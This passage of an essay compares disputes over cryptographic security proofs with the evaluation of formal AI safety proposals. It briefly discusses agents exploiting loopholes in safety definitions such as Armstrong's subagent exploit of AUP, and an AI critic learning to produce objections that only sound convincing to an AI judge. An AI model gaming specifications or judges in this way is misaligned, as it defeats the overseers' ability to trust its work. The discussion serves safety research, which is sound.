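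Koblitz and Menezes take an approach similar to the repair test when they consider what an error in a proof might mean. Someone may be able to fix the proof or prove a weaker result. If not, there may still be good reason to think that attacks will fail, or an attacker may be able to break the system. Mridul Nandi and colleagues found errors of several kinds. Researchers repaired the proof for one message authentication code but could recover only a weaker guarantee for another. An encryption method called XLS turned out to be completely insecure, and its designers withdrew it.

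Other systems failed because the proof described something slightly different from what people used. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve, each with an *x* and a *y* coordinate. Both devices then display a six-digit number calculated from the *x* coordinates and some random values, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Lindell published what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this procedure. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann found that an attacker could intercept the points and change each *y* coordinate to zero. The six-digit numbers still match, because they don't depend on *y*. If both devices have chosen even secret numbers, which happens a quarter of the time, they both end up with a key of zero, which the attacker knows.

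Lindell had treated each point as a single abstract object, so in his version the six-digit number depended on both coordinates. This abstraction made the proof manageable, but it also removed the detail that the attacker used, and the attack would almost always have failed against his version. Anyone could have raised this mismatch objection by comparing the proof with the Bluetooth standard.

### Definitions that a useless system can satisfy

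Koblitz and Menezes had been making such criticisms since 2004. When the *Journal of Cryptology* printed one of their papers, the editor wrote in an *Editor's Note* (2007) that it contained no theorems and that some researchers thought it unsuitable for the journal. Those researchers objected partly to the critique's form, much as critics object to the form of a proposal.

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, the cryptographer Goldreich (2006) replied that the fault usually lies in what people choose to prove. He gave several definitions of secure encryption as examples. One requires that an attacker can't work out the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted satisfies this definition, because the attacker learns nothing about the key. Another requires that the attacker can't recover the whole message. A scheme that encrypts only the second half of the message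 satisfies that one. These are exploits, and researchers have built schemes that met such definitions but that others later broke.

In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), the computer scientist Richard Lipton recalls finding a flaw of this kind in 1979. Shamir, Rivest and Adleman had described a way for two people to play poker over a communication channel without a trusted dealer. Each card is a number, and a player hides it by raising it to a secret odd power *a* and keeping the remainder after division by a prime *q*. With *q* = 7 and *a* = 5, card 2 becomes 4 and card 3 becomes 5. But some remainders can come from square numbers and others can't. When *q* = 7, squares that aren't multiples of 7 leave 1, 2 or 4, never 3, 5 or 6. Raising a number to an odd power doesn't change which group it belongs to, so anyone who sees a hidden card can tell which group the original card is in.

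Lipton showed that the dealer could use this fact to control who got the aces. Rivest quickly changed the protocol to prevent that, but the other player could still learn a little about the dealer's hand. Goldwasser and Micali then solved the problem with a randomised method, and later said that Lipton's attack had influenced their thinking about semantic security. Semantic security means, roughly, that an encrypted message must not help an attacker learn anything about its contents.

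In this case the exploits led to a lasting definition, whereas the subagent exploit kept recurring after repairs to AUP. Goldreich explains that such definitions succeed because researchers compare a real system with an imaginary ideal one, such as a perfectly private channel between two people. The definition therefore doesn't have to list every kind of leak. Safety researchers have no equally clear ideal for "low impact" or "corrigible", so cryptography's success with formal definitions may not carry over to these concepts.

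Goldreich also argued more generally that designers need precise language because they have to specify in advance everything that would count as damage, whereas people can describe the damage from an attack in ordinary language afterward. The attacker acts after the designer has finished and looks for situations the designer didn't imagine. Goldreich added that schemes based on intuition had failed far more often than schemes with clear definitions and proofs, though he gave no count.

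### Whether contrived counterexamples matter

Many security proofs replace a hash function, which scrambles a message into a short string, with an imaginary "random oracle" that gives a fresh random answer to every new question. Theorists have constructed protocols that are secure with the oracle but insecure with any real hash function. Koblitz and Menezes dismiss these protocols as contrived, since each violates obvious principles of good design and nobody would use it. They report that researchers have found no realistic failure in more than two decades of study. Some designers made their protocols more complicated to avoid the oracle, which made the protocols more vulnerable to other attacks.

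Goldreich would rather abandon the random oracle than rely on it as evidence of security. He argued that a contrived counterexample can show a conceptual problem more clearly than a realistic one, because it has fewer distracting details. He also warned that an attack that seems contrived can later harm real systems, as had happened with attacks in which someone can have messages of their choice decrypted.

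The same dispute arises over edge-case exploits of safety proposals. Armstrong's subagent is contrived in Goldreich's sense, since it isolates a problem in a world with two buttons. Koblitz and Menezes have good evidence that random oracles are safe in practice, but their evidence comes from protocols that people designed sensibly. A capable agent searching for a high score has no reason to prefer sensible designs. Goldreich's warning therefore applies strongly to an agent that plans, but less to a model in training, which mostly finds exploits close to what it already does.

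By 2019 the two sides agreed more than their language suggested. Koblitz and Menezes accepted that proofs make authors more careful and rule out whole categories of attack. In a comment on Lipton's post, the cryptographer Jonathan Katz called proofs an essential first step and said that practically minded cryptographers understood their limits as well as Koblitz did. The remaining disagreement was partly about the word "proof". Koblitz and Menezes would replace it with "argument", because outsiders may think that nobody needs to examine a system that someone has proved secure.

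### A false assumption behind many valid theorems

In October 2026, AI systems refuted an assumption that many theorems in computer science depended on. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The question is whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about 1,000 settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero.

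OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had found a faster method. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day and presents a method found by an internal Claude model. The exponent in the method's running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. Both companies had results checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

Theorems that assumed ETH are still valid. A typical one states that if ETH is true, then some other problem takes exponential time, and this statement holds even when ETH is false. But such a theorem is no longer evidence that the other problem is hard. The problem may still be hard, but researchers now need a different argument to show it.

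One algorithm settled the dispute over ETH because ETH was a mathematical statement. Disputes about premises are rarely settled as conclusively. Thorstad and Thornley still disagree about shutdown because they disagree about what future agents will care about. A safety theorem that depends on a mathematical conjecture could be refuted as suddenly as ETH was, while one that depends on a claim about how AI systems behave needs experimental evidence.

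The refutation also resembles a contrived counterexample in that it shows the assumption is mathematically false but gives nobody a quicker way to solve a real puzzle. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated when OpenAI's algorithm stops trying every setting and begins to save time. Even the faster version in the paper's appendix saves time only on puzzles with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a puzzle that large.

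### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Lipton describes an extreme case from 1976. Gerry Popek was leading a large project to prove that the core of an operating system could not leak information. He wrote a formula from set theory on a blackboard and said that the system would be secure if a function *f*, defined by thousands of lines of code, satisfied it. He expected the proof to take two years. Lipton then proved at the board that every function satisfies the formula, so proving it for *f* would not have shown that the system was secure.

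An automated prover could have found the same proof, and a proof checker would have accepted it. The project would then have had a verified theorem that gave no evidence about its operating system. Lipton exposed the problem because he noticed that his argument never used the code. Popek wasn't embarrassed and just said they would have to find another formula to prove.

The same gap can remain when the statement is not trivial. Researchers had published both machine-assisted and handwritten analyses of TLS 1.3, a protocol that protects internet connections. In 2019 Drucker and Gueron discovered that an attack on one of its modes could mislead a device about who it is communicating with. They warned that automatic tools can produce incorrect or incomplete proofs if the model leaves out an assumption.

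For the ETH result, Szeider checked the formal statement that OpenAI reported as verified and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the one in the paper. This check requires someone who understands both the formal language and the original question, but it is much less work than checking the proof because the statement is far shorter.

A verified proof can still be hard to understand. Xu Yue (2026) reported in *China Science Daily* that OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the work of understanding and verifying the result, and that he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo called the first version "completely unreadable", and the team wrote a clearer one before the release. The page for Anthropic's paper describes human understanding of it as "some parts". A safety researcher who received a verified counterexample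 in this form could know that a proposal fails without knowing why, which would make it hard to predict which repairs would work.

### What cheap search changes

Human experts had worked with ETH for 27 years before two companies published AI refutations within two days. If AI systems can search for mathematical counterexamples this effectively, the long delays that Koblitz and Menezes recorded may become much shorter. A safety proposal with a formula could face a serious search for exploits the day it appears, even if few people want to read the mathematics.

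A precise proposal saves the most time when a program can also check the counterexamples. Suppose an AI critic suggests 1,000 counterexamples to a proposal, and five of them are sound. If the proposal is a formula, a program can calculate the agent's score in each case and discard those where the harmful plan doesn't score well. A person then only has to judge whether the outcome is harmful in the few that remain. If the proposal is in prose, a person must first decide what it requires in each of the 1,000 cases, which takes 333 hours at 20 minutes each.

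An AI judge could do some of this reading, but the AI judges in the tests of debate and of OpenAI's Model Spec were too inconsistent to rely on alone. A critic trained to persuade such a judge might also learn to produce objections that merely sound convincing.

As searching for exploits gets easier, critics will probably find more of them in formulas even if formulas are no worse than before. A simple count of published exploits would then become a less reliable guide to which form is safer. Prose proposals could also benefit from this search. An AI system could generate hundreds of borderline cases, and the author would have to decide whether the proposal allows each one. Each decision would make the proposal more precise and give critics a definite claim to dispute, as happened with the rules of debate.
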